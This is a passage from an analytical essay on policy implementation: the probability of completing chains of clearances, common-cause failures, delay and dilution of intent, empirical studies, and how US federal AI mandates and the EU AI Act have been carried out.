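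Some chains may also show the opposite effect. Chen (2019) modelled a leader who buys votes one member at a time and pays in advance. She must fully compensate the first members she approaches, who are indispensable, but can offer close to nothing to later ones, who are not. Prices fall because the measure can pass without some of the members. When 70 clearances are all required, however, the last actor is as necessary as the first, and knows that the other 69 agreements are worthless without its own. It can therefore demand more than it would have dared to ask at the start.

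Whether momentum helps therefore depends on what the later actors want. Earlier agreements will reassure those who were unsure whether the project was sound or would ever happen. But actors who want concessions in return for agreeing will see that the sponsor has more to lose, which gives them more leverage.

### Whom to ask first

If the answers are independent, the order in which an implementer seeks clearances doesn't change the chance of getting them all, because the probabilities multiply to the same product in any order. The order matters a great deal if there is a bandwagon, where each clearance makes later ones more likely. Bowen advised implementers to start with the clearances they are most likely to get and to persist most at the beginning.

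Under the one-point rule, a second try helps more at the early clearances, because those are the most likely to fail. A programme that starts at 0.80 has a 0.10 chance of success with a single try at each clearance. Allowing a second try at each of the first ten clearances raises this to 0.44, while allowing it at each of the next ten instead raises it only to 0.18.

By the same logic, she advises seeking easy agreements first, because they are likely to succeed and improve the odds for the hard ones. The disadvantage is that the sponsor may spend years securing them before finding out that a hard one was never possible.

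Suppose a policy needs ten independent clearances, pursued one at a time, and each takes three months. Nine have a 0.95 chance of being granted and one has a 0.30 chance, so the overall chance of success is 0.19 in any order. If the hard clearance comes last, the sponsor will work for 24 months on average before succeeding or failing. If it comes first, the average is under ten months, because 70% of attempts end after the first three months. If the clearances also differ in how much time or money they take, the sponsor can minimize the average total by dividing each one's chance of failure by the amount it takes, then pursuing them from the highest result to the lowest.

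The two pieces of advice conflict when the hard clearance would benefit from momentum. Suppose its chance of approval is 0.30 if the sponsor asks for it first and 0.50 if the other nine have already agreed. Leaving it until last raises the overall chance of success from 0.19 to 0.32, so a sponsor with one policy and one opportunity should leave it until last. But a sponsor who is short of time and can replace a failed plan with another of the same quality should still ask for the hard clearance first. Counting failed attempts, asking for it first produces one success for every 51 months of work, compared with one every 76 months if it is left until last.

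Starting with the hardest link is also wise when the later steps commit money. EDA had paid for its buildings before it reached the hardest link, hiring the unemployed. Had it sought a firm commitment to hire before any construction, it might have been refused one, but it would then have lost only a few months of negotiation.

Negotiation scholars have studied the same choice. Muenster and Reisinger note that James Sebenius, writing in 1996, collected cases from land purchases to political endorsements in which the leader had to decide whether to approach the "harder" or the "easier" players first. The economic model in *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* favours going first to the party with more bargaining power, because if that party comes second, the sponsor expects to keep little of what the second deal yields, and this distorts the first deal. The result holds whether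 each party's deal helps or harms the other. However, it concerns the combined gains of everyone involved, not the chance of reaching agreement, so it supports talking to a powerful actor early but doesn't show that those talks are more likely to succeed.

An easy first agreement can make a later one harder. When the United States assembled a coalition against Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Israel appeared to be its strongest ally in the region and the likeliest to agree to join. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, Washington deliberately left Israel out and started with other countries, because formal Israeli membership might have kept many Arab states away.

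So Bowen's rule is a reasonable default for a sponsor who has one policy, expects each agreement to reassure the next actor, and can withdraw with little loss if the last one refuses. It works less well if the hard clearance depends on a fixed interest, because nine earlier agreements won't change that interest.

### One cause behind many refusals

A *common cause* is one event that makes many links fail together. Elections, changes of government, recessions and scandals can all do this. A common cause differs from a bandwagon because the links need only respond to the same event, not influence each other.

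The effect on the arithmetic is large. Suppose a chain has ten links and the political climate is good with probability 0.8. Each link succeeds with probability 0.99 in a good climate and 0.2 in a bad one, and within either climate the links are independent. The figures are invented, but it is common enough for most of the approvals to be routine while the government favours the policy and very doubtful once it doesn't.

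The average chance at a link is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.832. An analyst who multiplied that figure ten times would give the whole chain a chance of 0.16. The correct calculation treats the climates separately:

- In a good climate, all ten links succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904.
- In a bad climate, all ten succeed with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.
- The chain's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.904 plus a negligible amount, or 0.72.

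Multiplying the steps' success rates gives too low a chance of success here because the failures cluster in the bad fifth of cases, and further failures make no difference to a chain that has already failed.

Failures of backup routes are concentrated in the same way. Suppose the sponsor prepares three such chains, any one of which would be enough. Each has a 0.72 chance of success, so if they were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 0.98. But all three depend on the same climate. In a good climate at least one almost certainly succeeds, and in a bad one they all fail, so the actual probability is 0.80. The second route adds seven percentage points and the third less than one. Further routes of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the climate is good only 80 percent of the time.

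Both results hold well beyond this example. Esary and colleagues called a set of uncertain quantities *associated* if the covariance is zero or more between any two measures that never fall as the quantities rise. For links, this means roughly that learning some have succeeded never makes the others less likely to succeed. They proved that for associated parts, which either work or fail, the chance that all work is at least the product of their separate chances of working, and the chance that all fail is at least the product of their separate chances of failing.

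The climate example satisfies the condition. In their paper, independent quantities count as associated, and so do quantities that can only rise with associated ones. Each link's result depends on the climate and its own luck, which are independent, and an improvement in either can never make the result worse. The ten results are therefore associated, and so are the results of the three routes.

*STK3405*, Huseby and Dahl's lecture course at the University of Oslo, gives limits on the reliability of systems whose parts are associated. A *series system*, which works only if every part works, is at least as likely to work as it would be if its parts were independent, but no more likely than its weakest part. A *parallel system*, which works if any part works, is at most as likely to work as it would be if its parts were independent, but at least as likely as its best part. For 70 required clearances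 at 0.95 each, the overall chance is therefore between 0.028 and 0.95. Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation gives the lower figure, the minimum for associated clearances.

Shared causes of failure therefore make a long chain more likely to succeed than we would estimate by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. They also make having several backup routes less useful than it appears.

The condition can fail when two agencies draw on the same fixed budget, because a generous grant from one programme may leave less for the other. If a policy needs both grants, getting the first can make the second less likely, and the chain's chance of success can fall below the product of the links' separate probabilities. A change of government may also help some links and harm others. An incoming administration that dislikes regulation might refuse to draft rules but approve an equipment purchase within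 a week. Those two measures are therefore useful as alternatives but combine poorly in one chain.

A common cause can also look like momentum. In the ten-link example, the chance of success at the first link is 0.832. If it succeeds, the climate is probably good, and the chance at the second rises to 0.95. After two successes, the chance at the third is 0.98. An observer might conclude that each agreement was persuading others to agree, when the agreements were only evidence that the climate was good. If agreements do persuade others, a sponsor can improve the odds by collecting easy signatures. If a shared climate explains the pattern, easy signatures don't improve them, and the most useful first request is one whose answer depends heavily on the climate. In the example, a refusal at the first link means that the climate is bad with probability 0.95, so the sponsor has good reason to wait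 for a better one before trying the other nine links.

### What nuclear engineers measure

Engineers at nuclear power plants face the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps where one would do, but a batch of bad seals can disable both. Engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of such events for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts use the database.

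The main measure is the *alpha factor*, the share of failure events in which a given number of parts fail together. If n₁ events disabled one of two pumps and n₂ disabled both, the alpha factor for a double failure is

α₂ = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the fraction of failure events that disable both pumps is about 0.011. These shared failures account for most of the risk of losing both pumps. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in a thousand attempts. Over a million attempts, we would expect both to fail once if their failures were independent. But the two pumps will fail about 2,000 times between them, and if about 1 percent of those events disable both, there will be about 21 occasions when both fail. A second pump is still well worth having, but it reduces the risk much less than multiplying the two failure rates implies.

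The alpha factor also depends on the cause of failure. For pump failures, Ma and colleagues report 0.035 for environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperatures, which is about three times the overall figure. They report 0.019 for human error and 0.015 for faulty design. Analysts introduced this breakdown after the industry complained that a single factor included causes unrelated to the event under review. A policy analyst can borrow the idea by asking how many links or routes each possible problem would stop, since a new government may stop all ten approvals while an official's illness stops only one.

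Engineers decide in advance which parts are likely to fail together. An NRC document groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Policy routes can be grouped in the same way. Three bills that rely on the same majority, or three voluntary schemes that depend on the goodwill of the same few companies, belong in one group even if different people run them. Ma and colleagues mention the belief that equipment in different reactor units is usually less closely coupled than equipment within one unit, but the laboratory had not finished studying the question. By analogy, routes through different countries probably share fewer causes of failure than routes through different committees of one parliament, although an international recession could affect them all.

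The engineers have a record of past failures, though it is growing more slowly. The database gained about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that the factors will become harder to estimate. Policy analysts have no comparable database for clearances, so they have to estimate the probability of a bad climate by judgement. That probability is still easier to discuss than a correlation among ten links, because people can argue about how likely an election is to change the government and then about what the new government would approve.

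For a sponsor choosing a backup route, the important figure is its chance of success if the main route fails. In the ten-link example, adding two more routes like the first raises the overall chance of success from 0.72 to 0.80. Using a single backup instead, with a 0.5 chance of success in either climate, would raise it to 0.86.

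## Delay, dilution and reversal along the way

The calculations so far treat each clearance as either refused or granted in full and for good. In Oakland, agreements often came late, covered less than EDA had asked for, or did not last. A programme can lose most of its value in these ways even if no one refuses a clearance.

### Delay

Pressman and Wildavsky argue that a participant's speed depends on whether it favours or opposes the project, how strongly it does so, and what resources it can use. A keen supporter with staff to spare agrees quickly. A mild supporter agrees in principle and then turns to other work, as the Port's engineers did. A keen supporter with no power over the others, like EDA's task force, can't make them move faster. A mild opponent will often settle for a small concession, but a determined one whose consent is required can delay the work indefinitely. The Department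 of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) was a determined opponent of the training programme. The airline, EDA, the Department of Labor and a California state agency also had to approve the plan, and the reviews went on for nearly two years before HEW vetoed it in 1968.

Even participants who support a program can delay it by years. If Oakland's 70 clearances had come one after another and taken three weeks each on average, they would have taken 210 weeks, or about four years, even if everyone had agreed at the first request. The total would be the same if 60 of them took one week each and ten took 15 weeks each. This uneven split is more plausible where most participants are supportive, and it means a sponsor should focus on the slow clearances. Halving the time for those ten would save 75 weeks, compared with 30 weeks for halving the time for the 60 routine ones.

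Waiting also changes the project. By 1968 the Port expected the hangar to cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked EDA to cover the difference. EDA used the request to press the airline for firmer hiring promises, then turned the Port down early in 1969. Construction did not go forward in the meantime.

System dynamics models such loops by representing a process as stocks, such as money or trained workers, with flows and feedback between them. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* (2015) applied it to Oakland in what its abstract calls a "first draft". In a later version of the model, the government pays a company's claims more slowly when hiring falls behind schedule, and an uncooperative company retaliates by hiring more slowly still. If employment is 10 percent below target, payment takes 3 percent longer, and the company slows its hiring in proportion. The government meant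 the penalty to speed up hiring, but it adds to the delay. Even with a fully cooperative company and a training scheme that loses no trainees, employment in the model takes more than ten years to approach a goal that the government had planned to reach in five.

The model reproduces the roughly 100 jobs, out of a promised 3,000, that its builders believe the Oakland project created. This does not test the model, because they had set training capacity at zero and qualified applicants at 100, so it could not have produced more. The user also chooses how cooperative the company is. The simulation shows how a sanction could backfire, and there is a hint in the record that this one might have, since the airline apparently threatened to pull out when EDA tried to shift more of the financial risk onto it.

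### Dilution and diversion

Everyone who carries a policy forward has to decide what it means for their own work. Suppose a legislature wants safety inspections at 1,000 workplaces. The ministry writes a definition that leaves out a tenth of them. A regional agency drops a tenth of the remainder as low priority. Five more actors do the same, down to the inspector who skips the sites that are hard to reach. If each of *n* steps keeps a share *r* of what it receives, the share that survives is rⁿ, and here that is

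0.9⁷ = 0.478

Only 478 workplaces get an inspection, even though nobody has refused anything and each of the seven can truthfully report doing nine tenths of the task.

The 48 percent is the share of the legislature's intent that survives if every step happens, so the risk of refusal has to be counted separately. If each of the seven steps also has a 0.95 chance of happening, the chain has a 0.70 chance of reaching the end, and the average result is about a third of what the legislature wanted. For 80 percent of the intent to survive seven steps, each step would have to keep about 97 percent of what reaches it.

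Like the figures for clearances, the 90 percent is invented. The calculation also assumes that every change is a loss, but a court that reads the law broadly may restore some of what a ministry took out. If one of the seven steps adds a tenth instead of removing it, 58 percent survives.

Two classic books explain why the losses occur, and they suggest different remedies. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, caseworkers and others who deal with the public directly. They have more cases than they have time for, and their rules cannot cover every situation. They cope by making people wait, sorting them into rough types and concentrating on those they can help most easily. Lipsky argued that these routines together make up the policy the public experiences, whatever the statute requires.

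Danish research gives this some support. May and Winter (2008), in *Politicians, Managers, and Street-Level Bureaucrats*, found that politicians and managers had limited influence on whether caseworkers followed a national employment reform. The caseworkers' own understanding of its goals mattered more. A large percentage did follow the reform, so caseworkers with discretion do not necessarily defy national policy. *Effective Management for National or Local Policy Objectives?*, a study of welfare sanctions in Danish municipalities, credits managers with more influence. Local politicians helped to set local goals, and managers got their staff to comply with them. Good management may therefore widen the gap between national intention and local practice when local goals differ from national ones.

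Eugene Bardach, a colleague of Pressman and Wildavsky at Berkeley, was more interested in people who gain from distorting a programme. In *The Implementation Game* (1977) he compared implementation to assembling a machine from parts that belong to other people, each of whom can set terms for handing theirs over. He named the "games" they play. In "easy money", a contractor or grantee takes public funds and gives little in return. In "piling on", groups add their own aims to a programme that they see gaining support. In "tokenism", a participant makes a small, visible contribution and holds back the rest. In "tenacity", anyone able to block progress does so until the others meet their terms.

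World Airways' negotiations with EDA look a good deal like "easy money". The airline objected to any clause that would let EDA reclaim funds if EDA was unhappy with the hiring, and agreed only to include a hiring plan. Fewer clients or a simpler form might help an overloaded caseworker, but the airline was not short of time, so changes like these would not have affected its behaviour. To do that, EDA would have had to change what the airline got paid for.

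### Keeping agreements

Early in 1969 the airline told EDA that it was replacing its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minority workers. EDA had already counted agreement on the original plan as obtained. In a chain, an early agreement has to hold while the sponsor collects the later ones, and the longer this takes, the more chances someone has to back out.

The risk grows faster than the chain does. Suppose a sponsor obtains *n* agreements one at a time, at intervals of *d*. By the time the last one arrives, the first has had to hold for n − 1 intervals, the second for n − 2, and so on. The total is

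d × n(n − 1) / 2

If ten agreements are obtained three months apart, the earlier ones must hold for a combined 135 months, or just over 11 years, while the later ones are obtained. If each agreement has a 2 percent risk of withdrawal per year, the chance that all ten are still in place when the last is obtained is 0.80. With twenty agreements, the combined time is 47.5 years and the chance drops to 0.38. Doubling the number of agreements roughly quadruples the combined time because there are more agreements and each has to last longer on average. Obtaining the original ten one month apart instead of three would raise the chance from 0.80 to 0.93.

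These figures assume that withdrawals are independent and that nobody can repair them. A change of government may end several agreements at once, so the chance that all of them survive is higher than the formula gives, as the previous section explains. A sponsor can also renegotiate, as EDA did with the airline, though probably from a weaker position.

A party's commitment to an agreement may also change over time. A port becomes more committed once it has poured the foundations, while a company becomes less committed if EDA has paid it in advance. Bardach describes a related game, "odd man out", in which participants keep an exit open while they wait to see whether the others will commit. If many do this, each can cite the others' hesitation to justify its own.

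A clearance such as a permit for a hangar matters little once the hangar is built, but a promise to hire unemployed people has to be kept every year. If ten continuing agreements each carry the same 2 percent annual risk, the chance that all of them survive ten years of operation is only 0.13. Policies that aim at lasting changes in behaviour are therefore more exposed to reversal than those that end in a finished object. Legislators can also delay or revoke a law they have already passed, as has happened with rules on AI.

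### Do longer chains do worse?

Few researchers have compared programmes with different numbers of links. Hupe observes in *What Happens on the Ground* that mainstream implementation research still consists mostly of single case studies that measure results against the official goals. A few larger comparisons come close to a test, though.

Denmark supplied one by accident. A national reform of 2002 told employment services to put less weight on building skills and more on getting people into jobs quickly. From 2003 the state's own Public Employment Service applied it to people with unemployment insurance, while municipalities applied it to people without. Winter, Dinesen and May (2008), in *Implementation Regimes and Street-Level Bureaucrats*, surveyed 201 state and 389 municipal caseworkers in 2006, with response rates of 93 and 88 percent. They expected the state caseworkers to follow the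 reform more closely, because they belonged to the ministry that issued it. These were the average scores:

| Measure | Scale | State | Municipal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reform's goals in daily casework | 1 to 5 | 3.79 | 3.70 |
| Results that caseworkers believed they had achieved | 1 to 10 | 7.50 | 6.81 |
| Caseworkers' own support for the reform | 1 to 5 | 3.89 | 3.53 |
| Their managers' support, as caseworkers saw it | 1 to 5 | 4.17 | 3.84 |
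| Attention to laws and rules | 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 4.25 |
| Difficulty of placing clients in work | 1 to 3 | 1.53 | 2.41 |

The gap in daily emphasis is 0.09 points, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap in results looks more impressive, but the municipalities had clients who were harder to help. After adjusting for this, Winter and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.03 points on the ten-point scale, which is effectively zero. The results were also the caseworkers' own impressions, because job figures were not available for the period.

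The difference in emphasis also shrank to 0.03 points once the analysis adjusted for support for the reform and attention to rules. Winter and colleagues think the route works through these attitudes, so adjusting for them removes the effect they were looking for. The smaller figure therefore doesn't show that the choice of route made no difference. The loss of emphasis on the municipal route was small, and the unadjusted 0.09 points is the better estimate of it.

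The survey also shows influence fading from one level to the next. One extra point of managerial support went with 0.36 points more support from the caseworker, and one extra point of the caseworker's support went with only 0.10 points more emphasis in daily work. All the factors together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in emphasis among caseworkers.

The comparison is an imperfect test of chain length, though. The state service had a national authority, 14 regional managers and 44 local managers between the minister and the caseworker. The municipal route had fewer layers of management but passed through elected councils with their own priorities. The two routes differed mainly in how much freedom the people in the middle had, and even that difference produced only a slight departure from the reform.

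Development banks offer larger samples because they rate hundreds of finished projects on a common scale. Winters (2019), in *Too Many Cooks in the Kitchen?*, matched the ratings of 2,024 World Bank projects with records of who had paid for them. He expected outside funders to bring more meetings and reports, late payments and confusion about who was in charge. After allowing for size, country, sector, year of evaluation and type of loan, he found that projects with any outside funder were seven percentage points less likely to get a satisfactory rating, which 72 percent of all projects received. The statistical evidence for that gap is fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that these projects took longer, by 1.35 years.

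The number of funders, however, had no detectable effect. This matters more for the argument about chains than the seven points do. If each additional funder added a 5 percent risk of spoiling a project, the share of satisfactory ratings should fall by three or four points with each one. Winters estimated a fall of about one point, which he could not distinguish from zero. Longer projects did not get worse ratings either, so the extra 1.35 years do not explain the lower scores. He also reports a contrary result from Shin, Kim and Sohn (2017), who studied 647 World Bank projects and found better evaluations where more non-governmental organisations took part. Only 29 of those projects had non-governmental implementers, so a handful of good ones may explain this result.

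*Volume, Risk, Complexity* (Eilers, Kluve and colleagues, 2023) reports a second null result, from 1,124 evaluations of projects in 96 countries by the German development bank KfW. Each evaluation had separate ratings for qualities such as effectiveness and sustainability. Neither the number of institutions involved nor the type of partner was significantly associated with success. Projects did worse if they were technically complex, had long planned durations, or had a long gap between the commitment of funds and the signing of the contract.

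That interval is the closest measure in either dataset of the time a sponsor spends collecting clearances. A slow negotiation might damage a project because costs rise and allies leave in the meantime. But a weak ministry or a bad plan could also cause both the delay and the poor result, in which case signing sooner would not help. Eilers and colleagues suggest using a long interval as an early warning, which makes sense under either explanation.

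Both banks' ratings also leave out the failures that Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation is about, such as a proposal dropped because the fifth partner never agreed. KfW draws its sample from completed projects, and Winters counts funders who had committed by the time the World Bank approved a project. The two studies are therefore good evidence that projects with many partners, once under way, do not do much worse than others, but they cannot show how many partners it takes to stop a project from starting.

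### When a gap is a loss

Researchers who study implementation from the bottom up reject the assumption, made so far in this section, that departure from the original plan is damage. The Swedish political scientist Benny Hjern began with a local problem and asked the people dealing with it what they were trying to do and who they worked with. The networks he traced this way crossed agency boundaries, and an official programme was often only one of the resources people used. Lipsky's account of front-line work supports the same view. Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, object to treating implementation as whatever remains to be done after the real decisions. They argue that goals are often ambiguous and contested, and that approaches that look closely at the street level can explain more of what happens.

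The disagreement affects what researchers measure. In a top-down study, they judge what happens against the policy's goals and treat any difference as a deviation. In what Hupe calls an "upward" study, they start with the variation in what officials do and treat the policy's intentions as one possible cause among several.

On the Danish scale, caseworkers said whether they leaned towards "making demands on clients" or towards taking clients' problems into consideration, and the second answer counted as weaker implementation. A caseworker who got an ill client treated before sending out job applications would score badly, and might still get that client into lasting work sooner. The municipalities had the harder clients, but this does not seem to explain the whole municipal gap, because Winter and colleagues asked everyone to think of the same middling group, and the difficulty of a caseworker's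 own clients did not predict the answers. Many caseworkers doubted that the reform would work. If they were right, faithful implementation would have produced a design failure, and their resistance limited the damage. The survey has no data on actual jobs, so we can't tell from it whether they were right.

A gap between a policy's text and what is carried out is a loss when the people the policy was for get less of what it was meant to provide, and whoever changed it knew nothing relevant that its designers had missed. Asking who gained from the change helps identify a loss. World Airways' second hiring plan made life easier for the company and left fewer jobs for minority workers in Oakland, so it hardly counts as local adaptation. A school that moves a meals programme from noon to early morning because its pupils arrive hungry also departs from the text, but the pupils benefit.

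Good results do not fully justify departing from a policy, however, because the person who departs from it may be overruling someone who had the authority to decide. Winter and colleagues cite Max Weber's view that officials in a democracy should follow the rules whether or not they agree with them. A municipal council that softens a national reform can at least answer to its own voters, whereas a caseworker who softens it privately answers to no one, and other caseworkers may be bending it in the opposite direction. Departures are easier to defend when officials make them openly, because others can then copy the good ones and stop the bad ones.

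Legislators sometimes leave a goal vague because a precise one would have lost them the vote. The ministry that later chooses a meaning is then making the decision they avoided, and nobody can calculate what percentage of their intent it kept. We could calculate the 48 percent in the inspection example only because the imaginary legislature had asked for 1,000 workplaces.

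## How AI laws and pledges have been carried out so far

Alexander objected that nobody had measured the probabilities in Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation. Some measurements now exist for AI policy, covering American federal agencies, the European Union, a group of smaller AI powers and the AI companies. Most record whether somebody published a document or set up an office, and few record whether anyone behaved differently as a result.

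### Forty-five American requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked three American laws line by line. The AI Leadership Order, which President Trump signed in 2019, directed agencies to support AI research and plan how to regulate AI. His Trustworthy AI Order of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance, a centre of expertise and a new civil service job category for AI specialists.

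The researchers listed every instruction that an agency "shall" do something, which gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for signs that agencies had met each one. They gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous.

| Law | Verified as done | Unclear | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 2 | 12 | 2 |
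| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These are the whole numbers that fit the paper's percentages. Its text gives 11 verified requirements, but only 12 brings the total to 45.

The verified share is 27 percent, well under the 40 percent ceiling given in the paper's abstract. That difference matters less than the 26 unclear cases, because the completion rate would be 84 percent if agencies had met all of them. An unverified case may still have been completed, since an agency can join an interagency working group or run a training scheme without leaving evidence that an outsider would find.

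The seven requirements in the last column are firmer evidence of failure, since agencies had missed a deadline for each, but the failures were not all independent. The AI in Government Act told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on spending and management, to issue a memo on buying and using AI. Agencies then had six months to publish plans for following it. OMB did not issue the memo, so the agencies had nothing to plan for, and the missing memo accounts for two of the seven entries.

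Outsiders can fairly test whether agencies have met a requirement to publish something by searching for it. The AI Leadership Order contained a short chain of such requirements. OMB had to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI, and each agency with regulatory powers then had to post a plan. OMB issued its memo in November 2020, about 16 months late, and set a deadline of May 2021 for the plans. By November 2022, 36 of the 41 agencies (88 percent) had not posted one.

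The figure of 41 agencies is an estimate, because neither the order nor the memo named the agencies it covered. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee but got no answer. If only 20 agencies were covered, the five plans would represent 25 percent of them. Each plan counts as one completed link, but their content differed greatly. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

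The Trustworthy AI Order also required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. Of the 78 parent agencies, 78 percent had not published one, and neither had 47 percent of the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that earlier research had found using AI. Some published inventories had obvious omissions. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory, for example, left out a facial recognition system that its border agency had described in six published privacy assessments.

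Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, which vague instructions made worse. They did not test this explanation against others, including a plausible one they mention, that agencies may have seen little reason to hurry over an order from a president with six weeks left in office. After they released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. If the publicity prompted them, part of the problem was inattention, which a second request can often fix.

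### A better result in 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and the OMB memo that followed in March 2024 required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer. By 24 September 2024, each agency also had to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use the kinds of AI covered. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched for these documents and reported that 86 percent of large agencies had complied, compared with 12 percent for the earlier AI plans.

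The two percentages count different things. The 86 percent is 30 of 35 large agencies, and it includes statements of no AI use and documents that appeared up to four weeks late. Only 22 of the 35, or 63 percent, met the deadline. The 12 percent refers to another document and to a list of agencies that included many small regulators. The 2022 inventories allow a closer comparison, because Lawrence and colleagues reported them by size of agency:

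| Agencies compared | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 5 of 41 AI plans (12%) | 30 of 35 compliance plans or statements (86%) |
| Large parent agencies | 16 of 37 inventories (43%) | 30 of 35 compliance plans or statements (86%) |
| All parent agencies | 17 of 78 inventories (22%) | 55 of 86 compliance plans or statements (64%) |

The rate on the second and third lines doubled or tripled, which is a large improvement but smaller than the sevenfold one in the headline figures.

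Several things had changed at once. OMB issued its memo five months after the order, gave agencies a template to fill in and told them to post the result at a standard web address. The government's AI website listed the plans in one place. Each agency now had a named official who would look bad if it published nothing. Congress's audit office was also checking, and it found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it selected. Public interest in AI was also far greater by 2024 than in 2021. Wang and colleagues credit White House leadership, but their data cannot separate these causes. The changes kept every agency on the list and left the number of steps about the same, but they made each step easier to complete and harder to neglect.

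Fewer agencies met the more demanding criteria. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI. Twenty-five had written guidance for staff on generative AI, 14 had set up safeguards for it, and 9 explained how the safeguards worked. Of the 80 chief AI officers agencies had publicly named, 71 already held another senior post. Agencies outside the Department of Defense asked for an average of $270,000 to support these officers, and the Department of Commerce called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. After some interviews, the researchers worried about "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper but change little else.

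### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than four months after the deadline for the plans. OMB's memo stayed in effect for about ten more weeks, until a new memo replaced it in April.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes which of the 2024 memo's requirements its 2025 replacement kept. The 2024 memo had required agencies to tell people when AI affected a decision about them, let them opt out, and provide human review and a way to appeal. The 2025 memo kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals, but dropped the duties to give notice and offer an opt-out. An appeals process is much less useful to people who never learn that AI affected a decision about them, so dropping the notice requirement also weakened the appeals requirement.

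The inventories have lasted through two changes of president. One likely reason is that Congress wrote them into a statute in December 2022, which a president cannot cancel by order. Another is that an inventory takes little away from the agency that compiles it, whereas notice and opt-out give outsiders a way to interfere with the agency's work. Both explanations fit, and one case is not enough to choose between them. North Carolina, which Gaikwad and colleagues studied in detail, also limits outsiders' power over agencies. Its rules tell agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but add that this creates no enforceable right.

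The 2025 memo also called for new compliance plans from agencies within 180 days. Someone who counted only published plans might have missed that the duties behind them had shrunk since 2024, because the same kind of document appeared in both years.

### The European AI Act, link by link

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. These were its main links in early December 2026:

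| Link | Who has to act | Original date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies | April 2025 | Late |
| National authorities | 27 governments | August 2025 | 16 governments unfinished |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Developers | August 2025 | Began on time |
| Power to fine those developers | European Commission | August 2026 | Began on time |
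| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Developers and users | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Manufacturers | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The first two steps required someone to write a standard or choose a regulator, and both were late. The two steps that happened on time were dates set in the statute, which didn't require anyone to produce anything.

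A company whose product meets an official European standard can presume that the product complies with the Act. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the Act means by an accurate or robust system, and an inspector may disagree. The duties can apply without standards, but starting that way would have been difficult for both companies and inspectors.

The delay in choosing national authorities is harder to excuse, because the choice takes only a government decision and usually a short law. According to a Politico report relayed in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), sixteen governments missed the August 2025 deadline. More than a year later, six of them, including Austria and Belgium, had still not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. A member of the European Parliament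 asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against them. Germany has since finished choosing, with a law that, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), puts the federal network regulator in charge and leaves AI in financial services to the financial supervisor.

The same report mentions a delay similar to those in Oakland. Although governments generally like to receive computing centres, the Commission had to postpone a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres because national governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures.

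Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the standards and authorities were late. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the law's preamble gives both delays as reasons. It also points out that the new dates are fixed. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators amend the law again.

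The postponement can keep some high-risk systems outside the Act even after the new dates pass. Systems that reach the market before those dates fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A hiring tool launched in 2027 may stay outside the rules for years. AI products change often, which should limit the number that stay exempt, but developers now have a reason to argue that their updates are minor.

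The Omnibus also contained a much faster chain. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban began on 2 December 2026, about four months after the law took effect. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce it, and individuals can also go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban did not have to wait for a technical standard, but it began before its guidelines were final, with a draft open for comment until January 2027. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban can cover a general image tool if such images are a foreseeable result and its safeguards are inadequate. The lack of final guidelines matters in borderline cases because people will disagree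 about which safeguards are adequate.

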